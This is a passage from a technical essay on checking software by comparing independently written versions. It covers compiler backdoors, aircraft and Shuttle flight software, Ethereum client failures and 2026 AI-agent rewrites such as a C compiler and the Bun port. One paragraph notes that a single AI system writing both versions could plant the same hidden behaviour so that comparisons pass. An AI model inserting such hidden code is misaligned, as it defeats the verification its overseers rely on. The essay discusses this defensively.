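- *T* and the computers used for the check must not contain hidden code that affects these steps in the same way as the code in *A*.
- *T* must interpret every construct in *s* as the authors of *s* intended.
- Settings that influence the output, such as compiler options, must stay the same.
- The compiler must always produce the same output from the same input, so it can't include the current time or random values.

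If one of the last three conditions fails, it usually causes a false alarm, which someone can investigate, but if the first fails, a malicious compiler can pass. *T* can have flaws, or even other malicious code, as long as it does not have the same hidden code. This is much easier to meet than full independence.

A match proves that the binary corresponds to its source, but not that the source is sound. If someone wrote the backdoor openly into *s*, then *A*, *B* and *C* would all contain it and the final comparison would still succeed. People must still read the source to find a backdoor of this kind.

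Wheeler's method works because it tests the compiler on its own source, the input that triggers the attack. He considers comparing compilers on random programs "extremely unlikely" to find such a fault, because a random program won't resemble either the login program or the compiler. Random tests are also unlikely to find deliberate faults in other code. If a permission check grants access only when a request contains one particular 32-bit number, a million tests with randomly chosen numbers have about one chance in 4,300 of including it.

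The check is weaker still when the two versions have related authors. If the same AI system writes both, it can put the same hidden behaviour in each, and their outputs will match even if a test reaches the trigger. Wheeler similarly says that using an old version of *A* as the second compiler is better than having none, but is a weaker test because an attacker may have compromised an ancestor of both.

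## Independent versions running side by side: aircraft, spacecraft and Ethereum

Some systems run separately written versions together and compare their results for as long as the system is in use. An engineer can't investigate a disagreement during a flight, so the designers have to decide beforehand how the system will respond. These systems have run far longer than any laboratory experiment, and they depend on sensors, settings and timing, which experiments with short programs mostly leave out.

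### Airbus: a second program checks the first

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers turn the pilot's stick movements into electrical commands that move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft* (Briere, Favre and Traverse, 2001) describes how this works on the Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988. The A320 has five flight control computers and can fly safely on any one of them. Each computer has two channels, each with its own processor, memory and power supply. The command channel works out where a control surface should be and moves it there. The monitoring channel calculates the position separately, using different software. If the two results stay too far apart for too long, the computer disconnects itself and a standby computer takes over.

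Like the tolerance in a convergence test, this limit has to balance false alarms against missed faults. The designers therefore worked out the largest undetected error that the aircraft's handling and structure could tolerate. Flight control suits this approach because, as Bishop notes, most control programs correct small errors as new measurements arrive.

The A320 has two types of flight control computer. Thomson-CSF made the two that control the elevators and ailerons, and SFENA and Aerospatiale made the three that control the spoilers and elevators. The types have different processors, design teams and functional specifications. Each type also has separate programs for its two channels, so the aircraft carries four programs, although one could do the job. Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris write in *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* that the second type is deliberately simpler. It leaves out functions such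 as stall protection, and they expect this simplicity to make it more robust.

The two channels inside one computer have more in common. On the A340, a tool generates the primary computer's code from a graphical specification, using one translator for the command channel and another for the monitoring channel. A fault in one translator should cause a mismatch between the channels, but a wrong formula in the specification would pass through both translators. The simulators engineers use to check the specification share parts with this tool. Briere and colleagues count that as an advantage because it makes the simulation more like the real software. But a fault in the shared parts could affect the simulation and the aircraft in the same way.

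Keeping the design teams apart has also become less effective. Traverse and colleagues report that so few suppliers now make electronic components that two teams choosing separately will probably pick some of the same components. Airbus therefore has the teams agree to use different ones.

### Forty million flight hours

By 2006, according to Traverse and colleagues, fly-by-wire Airbuses had flown more than 40 million hours with a satisfactory record. Even a perfect record of that length would not prove that the system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. With no such failures in 40 million hours, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 3 divided by 40 million, or about one in 13 million hours, which is 75 times the permitted rate.

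The safety record also doesn't show how much the different programs contributed to it. Airbus developed the software to aviation's strictest standard, tested it on simulators and test aircraft, and put the computers in separate parts of the aircraft. The A320 also kept mechanical controls for the rudder and tail trim as a backup. Any of these measures might account for much of the safety record. To measure the contribution of the different programs, an investigator would need to know how often one program made an error that another caught.

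Traverse and colleagues describe two in-service failures where having two types of computer helped. On an A320, the air conditioning failed and both elevator-aileron computers stopped in the heat, because one batch contained a component that could not withstand the specified temperatures. On an A340, an unusual failure in a single component temporarily stopped all three primary computers. Both were hardware faults, so they are good evidence for using different components but provide no evidence about using different software.

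### Boeing: one program on three kinds of processor

The Boeing 777 has three primary flight computers, each with three processing units called lanes. FlightGlobal reports that the lanes in each computer use different microprocessors but perform identical calculations. *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001) explains that two lanes can shut out a third that gives a wrong output. The three computers also compare their commands, and each sends out the middle value. If they calculate 2.0, 2.1 and 9.0 degrees for a control surface, all three send 2.1.

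Boeing originally planned to write the software in three languages. Keith Hill, chief engineer for the 777's embedded software, writes in *Comments on aspects of Mary Schiavo's book "Flying Blind, Flying Safe"* (1997) that Boeing instead wrote one program in Ada and compiled it for three different microprocessors. In *Re: Ada / Boeing 777*, Garlington (1996), a Lockheed engineer, recalled that Boeing also used three different compilers. A compiler error should therefore affect only one lane in each computer, but a mistake in the Ada program would affect all nine lanes. All three computers might then wrongly calculate 9.0 degrees, and the middle value would also be 9.0.

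Hill gives few reasons for the change. He says both approaches have advantages and disadvantages and that Boeing chose a single language after long study. He adds that the decision raised Boeing's short-term costs, so the aim was probably not just to save money. The Seattle Times' *Computer With Wings* (1995) reported that Boeing had abandoned a "conservative development strategy" as it hurried to meet its delivery deadline. If that refers to the three languages, both accounts could be true, since a change can cost more and still save time. Hill considered the newspaper biased against Boeing, but he was defending software he had been responsible for.

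Pehrson's *Software Development for the Boeing 777* gives more practical reasons for a standard language across the whole aircraft. Developers can share tools that would be difficult or impossible to build for several languages. Boeing also found no link between a system's language and the number of problems in it. Requirements caused far more trouble. When engineers analysed the database that defined how the aircraft's systems exchanged data, they found more than 50,000 discrepancies in the first two months.

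Pehrson does not discuss the flight computers' common program, but his account makes Boeing's choice easier to defend. Unrelated compilers seldom make the same mistake, whereas authors who work from the same requirements often do. Boeing varied the compilers, where separate development works best. It had to rely on careful requirements, review and testing to keep mistakes out of the shared Ada program, because comparing the lanes can't reveal them.

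Comparing lanes also can't catch every fault in the data they receive. On 1 August 2005, a 777 flying from Australia to Malaysia on autopilot had a serious upset. *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software* (Johnson and Holloway, 2007) cites the official finding that the unit supplying motion data had used readings from an accelerometer with a known fault. A mistake in the unit's software allowed those readings to reach the primary flight computer and the autopilot. Three separately written versions of the flight computer's program would not have corrected those readings.

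### What credit the standards give

DO-178C is the main guidance on aircraft software. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* classes it as a way to avoid faults, and dissimilar versions as a way to tolerate the faults that remain. The paper describes the independence these versions provide as typically limited. According to DO-178C, developers usually can't measure the protection that dissimilar versions give, so they normally add them on top of full verification. They can do less verification only if a safety assessment shows that the possible loss of the system's function would be acceptable.

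Airbus did the full assurance work and added dissimilar software as well, without asking to do less in return. Traverse and colleagues, writing before DO-178C appeared, say the rules did not clearly require a system to tolerate its own design faults unless the manufacturer wanted to do less assurance work. Briere and colleagues write that dissimilarity "is not used to reduce the required software quality effort". Aircraft manufacturers aren't normally allowed to do less assurance work because they use dissimilar software, and a project likewise shouldn't skip code review because its versions agree in a convergence test.

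At its highest safety level, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, recommends versions written from the same requirements and highly recommends versions written from different ones. One level down, it recommends only versions written from different requirements. This fits Bishop's argument that diversity is often more useful at the level of the whole system, where it can also protect against a mistaken requirement. In Canada's CANDU nuclear reactors, for example, two different computer systems trigger two separate shutdown mechanisms, so their outputs don't have to match.

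### The backup that delayed the first Space Shuttle

Four of the Space Shuttle's five identical computers ran the same primary program, written by IBM. A single fault in it could have stopped all four in mid-flight, so in 1976 the project decided to run a backup program by another company, Rockwell, on the fifth. Garman, who helped to run NASA's Spacecraft Software Division, writes in *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* (1981) that IBM and Rockwell worked from the same requirements and used the same programming language and compiler, but different operating systems.

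The backup had to be ready to take over at any time, so it followed the flight by reading the sensor data that the primary program requested. If data arrived at an unexpected time, the backup stopped reading from that source, in case a failing primary program was corrupting the data. The two programs therefore needed a common timetable. The backup gave every task a fixed slot, while the primary ran whichever task was most urgent. The primary's developers made it imitate a fixed timetable but left a few tasks unconverted.

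About 20 minutes before the planned launch on 10 April 1981, astronauts and technicians tried to start the backup and could not. The cause had been building up for two years:

1. The primary computers had to agree exactly on the time, but their clocks would have given slightly different readings. They therefore took the start time of the next task in a queue as the current time. The first computer to start could use its own clock, because its queue was supposed to be empty.
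2. About two years before the launch, a change to the start-up code put an entry in that queue. The entry was so close to the real time that it did no harm.
3. A year later, developers lengthened a delay in the same code to fix another problem. This moved the entry further into the future. In one start out of 67, the first computer would now calculate that the time for starting its tasks had already passed.
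4. This happened when NASA started the first computer for the launch. The operating system moved almost every task back by one cycle. One of the unconverted tasks, which collected commands from mission control, stayed on time and so ran one cycle ahead of the rest.
5. The backup received this data earlier than it expected and stopped reading from two of the four main groups of sensors and controls.

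The primary program had run perfectly for almost 30 hours, so everyone at first blamed the backup. Restarting the computers cleared the problem, which NASA's *40 Years Ago* calls a "computer software problem". The Shuttle took off on 12 April, two days after the problem occurred, and an IBM analyst worked out the full explanation about eight hours after launch.

Redundancy contributed to this failure in two ways. The primary computers used the queue as a clock only because several of them had to agree on the time. The error then stopped the launch only because the backup depended on the timetable. Garman says the fault was not critical to the flight, so without the backup the Shuttle could probably have launched on the first attempt. The disagreement exposed a real mistake that testing had missed, but only during the launch attempt.

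Tests were unlikely to find the mistake. Most simulations began from a saved state to avoid a full start, and a 95% chance of seeing a problem that occurs once in 67 starts would have required about 200 full starts. The problem apparently did appear in one laboratory about four months before the flight, but nobody recognised it. This is a good reason to investigate a mismatch even if it disappears on the next run.

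Garman reports that people on the project still argued about whether the backup had made the Shuttle more reliable overall. The backup protected against a fault that would stop all four primary computers, but it also made the system more complex. A project that compares versions only during development avoids most of this added complexity, because the versions never have to work together in service.

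### Ethereum: five programs that must agree

Ethereum is a network of computers that keep a common record of accounts and transactions. They add transactions in blocks, and validators, participants who have put down a deposit, vote on which blocks to accept. Each validator uses an execution client, a program that processes the transactions, and a consensus client, which handles the voting. Separate teams write the execution clients, such as Geth, Nethermind, Besu, Erigon and Reth, from a common specification.

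The clients must calculate the same result for every block. If one client accepts a block and another rejects it, their users end up with different records. A block becomes final only when validators with at least two-thirds of the total deposits support it, so a serious split can prevent the network from finalizing new blocks.

On 24 February 2025, developers tried an upgrade called Pectra on a test network called Holesky. Validators make their deposits through a program on the network called the deposit contract. Tim Beiko of the Ethereum Foundation, quoted by ForkLog, explained that execution clients had not previously needed to treat this contract as special, because consensus clients read the deposits from it directly. After Pectra, execution clients needed its address, which differs on each network. According to Beiko in Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #206 Writeup*,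 three of the five teams had not set the correct address for Holesky.

Shortly after the upgrade, Geth, Nethermind and Besu accepted an invalid block. Seri-Levi's *The Pectra Holesky Incident*, an account from the developers of the consensus client Lighthouse, says the teams found the cause within an hour. Erigon and Reth had the right address and, according to EthStaker's *Holesky invalid block* (2025), worked correctly.

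EtherWorld's *Holesky Testnet Incident Postmortem Report* says that one of the three clients had no address at all, rather than a wrong one. This made no difference to the outcome, because a client with either fault will overlook a deposit on Holesky. The clients' deposit records will therefore match but be wrong.

Suppose a project had checked that block with a random selection of these five clients. In 3 of the 10 possible pairs, both clients would have accepted the invalid block. With three clients, all would have accepted it in only 1 of the 10 possible groups, so a rule that required agreement would have raised an alarm in the other 9. A majority vote among three would have accepted the block in 7 of the 10 groups. Comparing all five would have exposed the problem, but a majority vote among them would still have accepted the block.

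Finding the cause was much quicker than repairing the network. Many validators had already voted for the chain containing the invalid block. A validator's software normally keeps it from voting for conflicting chains, because the network takes part of the deposit of any validator that does. This protection made it hard for those validators to return to the correct chain. In its log, EthStaker first told validators to leave the protection on, but by 28 February it was telling them to remove it. EtherWorld's *Aftermath of Holesky Testnet Incident* describes a long period in which the network could not finalize blocks.

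A second test network, Sepolia, had trouble on 5 March. Beiko (2025), in *Sepolia Pectra Incident Update*, reports that an issue with its deposit contract, which only approved users can use, prevented many execution clients from including transactions in blocks. Once again, several separately written clients had failed together because of something none of their teams had designed. The network returned to normal about six and a half hours later. Developers said that neither problem could have occurred on Ethereum's main network, because both came from details specific to a test network.

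### When only one client is wrong

Three days after the Holesky failure, a different fault showed how useful separate clients can be. *BLS12-381 Pairing Consensus Issue* (2025) describes a report, submitted through a competition for finding faults in Pectra, that contained three test cases for a new cryptographic function. Nethermind passed all three, while Geth passed only the first. The Ethereum Foundation's security team received the report at about 3.45 pm and had confirmed the disagreement by 5 pm. Pectra had not yet reached the main network, so this worked much like a convergence test. The mismatch exposed the fault, and the specification showed that Geth was wrong.

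The main network has had failures of this kind too. In January 2024, a fault in Nethermind stopped computers running it from processing a valid block. The other clients processed the block, and the network carried on because only a small share of validators used Nethermind. Most used Geth at the time, and the same fault in Geth would have been far more serious. Separate versions protect Ethereum only if its users spread themselves among them, which careful programming cannot ensure.

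The Geth and Nethermind faults each affected one team's code, so another team's client could expose the fault or keep working. On Holesky, the teams made the same omission in configuring their clients, and their separate code for processing transactions could not correct it.

### Settings and test data

A convergence test can miss this kind of mistake even if every version is perfect. Suppose someone enters the daily limit in the bank's settings file as £5,000 when it should be £500. All three versions will allow a payment of £4,000, and their outputs will match. If the project ran its million comparisons with a correct test file and the mistake is only in the live file, the comparisons can't detect it.

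The bank should therefore repeat part of the test with the settings, libraries and data sources that the module will use in service. It should also have somebody take the limit from the original policy without looking at the file, since all three programs read the same number and comparing them would not reveal an error in it.

Shared test data needs the same care, as the wrong acceptance test in the reactor project showed. On Holesky, even a million test blocks would have shown no disagreement among the five clients if none contained a deposit. One block with a deposit, checked against a correct answer worked out by hand, would have exposed all three faulty clients, as long as the test used Holesky's own settings.

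## Reports from single projects in which AI rewrote software

The laboratory experiments mostly used short programs. In 2026, several developers reported using AI agents to write or rewrite much larger ones and checking the results against another version. Most of these reports come from the people who built the software, and they have no control group, so nobody knows how well another method would have worked for the same effort.

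### Five versions of a drawing program

Hickey used the coding agent Claude Code to make five versions of his drawing application, Jas, from one shared specification. Four are in Rust, Swift, OCaml and Python, and the fifth is a simpler browser version. Each version contains an interpreter, a program that reads the specification at start-up and builds the panels, menus and dialogs from it. Ordinary code covers only what the specification can't express. The colour panel needed about 1,300 lines of such code in Rust, 59 in Swift and none in OCaml.

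Hickey compared the versions mostly by hand, working through numbered lists of actions in each. Within an hour of starting on the colour panel, he found that they handled grey differently. When a user picked a green with a hue of 120 and dragged the saturation down to zero, the colour became grey, which looks the same at any hue. The Python and Rust versions reset the hue to 0, which is red, while the OCaml and Swift versions kept it at 120. When the user dragged the saturation back up, the Python and Rust versions showed red and the other two showed green. The specification did not cover this case, so Hickey changed it to require every version to keep the hue.

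All four versions displayed the same grey at zero saturation, so a test that compared only the displayed colour at that point would have missed the difference. A test could have found it by running one more step or by comparing the stored hues. Any module that stores data between calls needs tests like these. The bank's payment check is one such module, because each payment changes the total that applies to the next.

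A similar disagreement arose over printing colours, which mix cyan, magenta, yellow and black. At 100% black, the other three colours make no visible difference. Three of the four main versions set them to zero, so a user who raised the black to 100% and lowered it again lost the original colour. Hickey decided that the fourth version, which kept the values, was right. If he had built only two of these four versions, chosen at random, there would have been a 50% chance that they matched because both had the unwanted behaviour. A majority vote among any three of them would have favoured the unwanted behaviour.

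Hickey reports that most gaps in the specification appeared when he added a second version. A third exposed some subtler ones, and later versions mainly confirmed that he had carried the corrections over. One would expect this pattern if the specification contained sentences with two equally natural readings. If each author independently has an even chance of choosing either reading, two versions disagree 50% of the time, three 75% and four 87.5%. Rarer misreadings take more versions to find. If one author in ten misreads a sentence, two versions disagree 18% of the time, three 27% and four 34%.

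Jas's observation is also an impression from one project, not a count. In Valentin and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, comparing ten programs exposed errors in many more tasks than comparing two did. Other projects should therefore be cautious about stopping at three versions just because Jas seemed to need no more.

The Jas versions were far from independent. They shared a developer and an interpreter of about 12,500 lines. The interpreter began in Python, and Hickey reused or translated it for the other languages. Changes usually passed from one version to the next in a fixed order, along with what he had learned from the earlier ones. The agent also kept 57 memory files of decisions and corrections from one session to the next. A mistake in any of these could have reached all five versions. The disagreements are good evidence that comparison finds gaps in a specification, but agreement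 between the versions adds little evidence that they are correct.

### An argument about specifications

In June 2026, Hickey's paper prompted Derek Jones, who writes the blog The Shape of Code, to start a discussion among safety engineers on the System Safety mailing list. In *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, Jones (2026) argued that language models had removed the objection that N-version programming costs too much, and that the problem of correctness had moved from the code to the specification. In a later message, he said he expects mistakes in turning a specification into code to become a much smaller issue as models improve.

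Steve Tockey replied that the correctness of code has always depended on its specification, and that people and machines need the same amount of detail to write correct code. He also expected models to repeat human mistakes, because programmers tend to make the same errors and models learn from existing code, which is full of them.

Martyn Thomas said that programmers who have learned in much the same way make the same oversights, and he worried that language models may have a similar weakness. He wanted more research before anyone claimed that the technique was good enough for safety applications, and he noted that Hickey had made no such claim.

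Jones answered that a project could reduce the overlap by using models trained mainly on text from different cultures, such as Chinese and US models, and by using different programming languages. The day before, he had dismissed the five languages in Jas as "just for bragging rights".

Earlier experiments give some support to each of them. Liu compared three Chinese models and one American model, which is close to what Jones proposes, and some unanimous results were still wrong. Nogueira and colleagues' results favour using several models over several languages. Models do not always inherit common human mistakes, such as forgetting the swap in the 3n+1 problem, although Tockey's argument sounds convincing.

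Jones is probably right about the direction of change, but the move from code to specification is not complete. Many AI-written missile programs shared a mistake about circles that seems to have come from the programming rather than the specification, which is a good reason to share Thomas's caution.

### Copying and writing separately

The other projects compared AI-written code with existing software. The meaning of a match therefore depends on whether the AI system worked from a specification or copied the existing program.

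Suppose the bank's old payment module refuses a total of exactly £500, although the specification says to refuse only totals over £500. An author who works from the specification will probably allow the payment, and the mismatch will expose the fault. If the author copies the old module's behaviour instead, the outputs will match and the comparison will miss the fault.

A match with an independently written version can be much stronger evidence that the old module is right than a match with a copy. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the old module handles some case wrongly, and only one wrong answer is possible. If the new version independently has the same 10% chance of being wrong, both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time. A match therefore lowers the chance that the old module is wrong from 10% to about 1.2%. A perfect copy matches whether the old module is right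 or wrong, so after a match the chance is still 10%.

Copying is still the right method when the aim is to keep a program's behaviour unchanged. If the old module has worked well for years, a match on realistic inputs is evidence that its replacement will work about as well, but it is not an independent check on whether the rules in the code are correct.

### A C compiler checked against GCC

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Anthropic, February 2026), Carlini describes how 16 AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler in two weeks for just under $20,000. It consists of about 100,000 lines of Rust and can build the Linux kernel for three types of processor. The agents worked on one shared body of code, so they produced a single version. They had no internet access and did not translate an existing compiler, but they used one, GCC, to find and fix their mistakes.

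The kernel was difficult because it is one enormous task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. Carlini solved this by treating GCC as a known-good reference:

1. A test program chose files at random, compiled most of the kernel with GCC and compiled the remaining files with the new compiler.
2. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in the remaining files.
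3. If the kernel failed, the test program compiled some of those files with GCC instead and tried again, to narrow down the cause.

If one of 64 files causes a fault, repeatedly halving the set of possible files finds it in six rounds. Different agents could therefore work on different files. Some faults appeared only when the new compiler compiled a particular pair of files, and finding these took a further search for pairs.

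The compiler passed 99% of the tests in most of the suites Carlini used. It still relies on GCC to compile one part of the Linux kernel for ordinary PC processors, because its own 16-bit code was too large for the space Linux allows. Carlini's demonstration also used GCC's assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program. Comparing the result with GCC's can't reveal faults in these parts, because both versions use GCC for them.

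The compiler also accepted programs that a C compiler should reject. Jones (2026), in *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler*, tested it on examples from his book on the C standard. It handled many rare features of the language but, for example, reported no error for arithmetic on a structure, which is a group of variables stored together, or for conflicting declarations of the same name. Jones blames the training data, because most published C code compiles and so contains no such errors.

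The choice of test inputs probably contributed as well. The Linux kernel and the other large projects are valid programs, so a compiler that never rejects anything can build them correctly. GCC could have been the reference here too, if the comparison had included enough invalid programs. Jones mentions a free collection of tests for the 80 relevant sections of the standard.

This gap would be far more serious in safety-relevant code, whose main job is often to refuse requests. If the bank took its million test payments only from those it had allowed in the past, a module that allowed every payment would give the same result as a correct one on every test.

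Jones also found code for an optimisation that should remove repeated calculations, but saw no sign of it in the machine code from a few tests. The compiled programs give the same answers with or without the optimisation, so comparing their outputs would not reveal the problem, which in this case affects only speed.

GCC has bugs of its own, so a project that relies on it may change correct code to match one of them. Regehr describes a tool from his research group, YARPGen, that avoids this for some tests. It computes what each of its random test programs should print, so it can detect a faulty compiler without relying on another compiler.

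### Bun: a deliberate copy

Bun is a program for running and building JavaScript applications. Jarred Sumner wrote the original version in the language Zig, and Anthropic bought the project in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 AI agents at a time translated Bun's 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days, for about $165,000. Sumner wanted Rust's protection against memory errors without changing what Bun did, so the agents translated file by file and followed a guide that matched Zig patterns to Rust ones.

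Other agents reviewed the translation, and the existing test suite checked its behaviour. The tests are written in TypeScript, so they work with either version. On Linux alone they make nearly 1.4 million checks. At first, 972 test files failed, and two days later 23 did. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on all six platforms.

One early failure occurred because a test relied on a limit of the old program, not because the new code was faulty. The test passed only if Bun reported an error when reading a settings file with 25,000 levels of nesting. The Rust version needed less memory for each level, so it read the file successfully and failed the test.

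By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the translation had introduced and the tests had missed, all of which the team had fixed. Several came from lines that look alike in the two languages but behave differently:

- One Zig line added a file to a list and checked the result. In Rust, the compiler removes checks of that type from the release build, and the step that added the file disappeared with it. Debug builds worked correctly, so only a test of the release build could have exposed the fault.
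- The Zig version ignored a leftover byte at the end of some text files. The Rust version called a library function that crashed instead.
- An agent left a temporary value of 64 where the Zig code used 2,048. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded.

The last of these also exposed a fault that the agents had copied. The Zig code went one place past the end of a list, but it had room for so many names that real projects did not trigger the fault. With less room, they did, and Rust stopped the program. Until then, the two versions could have agreed on any number of ordinary tests while both contained the fault.

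Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, thinks Sumner relied too heavily on the tests. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), he asks how a test suite that could not catch the bugs in the Zig code could be enough for a million lines of unreviewed code. Sumner's figures support the claim that the tests missed bugs, because he lists 128 in the last Zig release that the Rust version fixes. But "unreviewed" is too strong, since AI reviewers checked the translated code before it was merged and Sumner read a lot of it himself alongside the original.

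Since the merge, a random test generator has run Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files, 100 billion times, leading to about 15 proposed fixes. Such testing is good at finding crashes in either the new code or the old logic it copied. It is much less likely to catch cases where both versions return the same wrong answer.

### Rebuilding programs from their behaviour

The benchmark MirrorCode measures how well AI agents can recreate a program without reading its code. The research organisation Epoch AI developed it with METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. Each agent gets the original program's documentation and some example tests, and can run the program as often as it likes. The agent's version must then print exactly the same output as the original on every test. On average, 34% of the tests are hidden from the agent, so it can't succeed by storing a table of answers.

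Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. The best rebuilt versions matched the original on 2,000 of 2,001 tests, and the one mismatch was an unusual case in a little-used command for changing dates. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* gives early results for the whole MirrorCode benchmark. Solve rates were 56% for Opus 4.7, 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and no model fully rebuilt any of the largest programs. Failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests.

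These scores measure how faithfully an agent can copy a program, because the benchmark treats the original as correct by definition. If gotree outputs a wrong answer in one of the tests, an agent's version must output the same wrong answer to get full marks. The hidden tests check whether the copy works on new inputs, but they don't check whether the original is correct.

Letting an author run the other version would ruin a convergence test. If the programmer of the bank's version H could send payments to version A, she could settle the question about midnight by trying one, and she would copy any mistake in A's answer into H. Training data can unintentionally have a similar effect. The MirrorCode programs are mostly open source, so the models have probably seen the originals. Epoch AI found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some they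 seemed to have memorised. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain most of the results, although it may have helped.

### Matching screens and hidden values

An open contest to translate the game NetHack from C into JavaScript shows how a program can match the visible output while getting the calculation behind it wrong. The contest replays 88 recorded games, half of them secret, to compare about 22,000 screens. *Hunting Zombies* (Bau, 2026) compares two AI-written entries, Xeophon and Lockwo.

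In one public game, a pony bites a zombie and destroys it. Both entries draw exactly the right screens. Lockwo's code subtracts the damage from the zombie's health, removes the zombie when its health reaches zero and raises the pony's maximum health from 7 to 8, as the original does. Xeophon's code has a special case for a saddled pony. It removes the zombie while the zombie still has 2 health points, and the pony gains nothing.

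The contest also tracks each use of random numbers, but this did not expose the difference because Xeophon's code makes the same dice rolls as the original and ignores some of the results. Having versions output more values, as in the payment check, therefore helps only if those values depend on the calculation that matters.

Owen Lockwood, who built the Lockwo entry, changed the original game to record hidden values, such as each monster's position and health, after every keystroke. His JavaScript version recorded the same values, and a comparison tool reported the first difference. In one secret game, Xeophon's code put a monster three squares from its proper place, but the screens matched for 60 keystrokes because the monster was in darkness. Lockwo's code had the monster in the right place throughout.

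Lockwo scored fewer points than Xeophon overall but kept much more of its performance on the secret games. Bau gives most of the credit to comparing hidden values. That is plausible, but Lockwood also gave his agent the matching C code for each task and rejected changes that broke earlier work. Two entries are too few to separate these effects. His method also needs an original whose hidden values are worth copying. Two versions written separately from a specification may store quite different data, so their authors would first have to agree on which values both must report.
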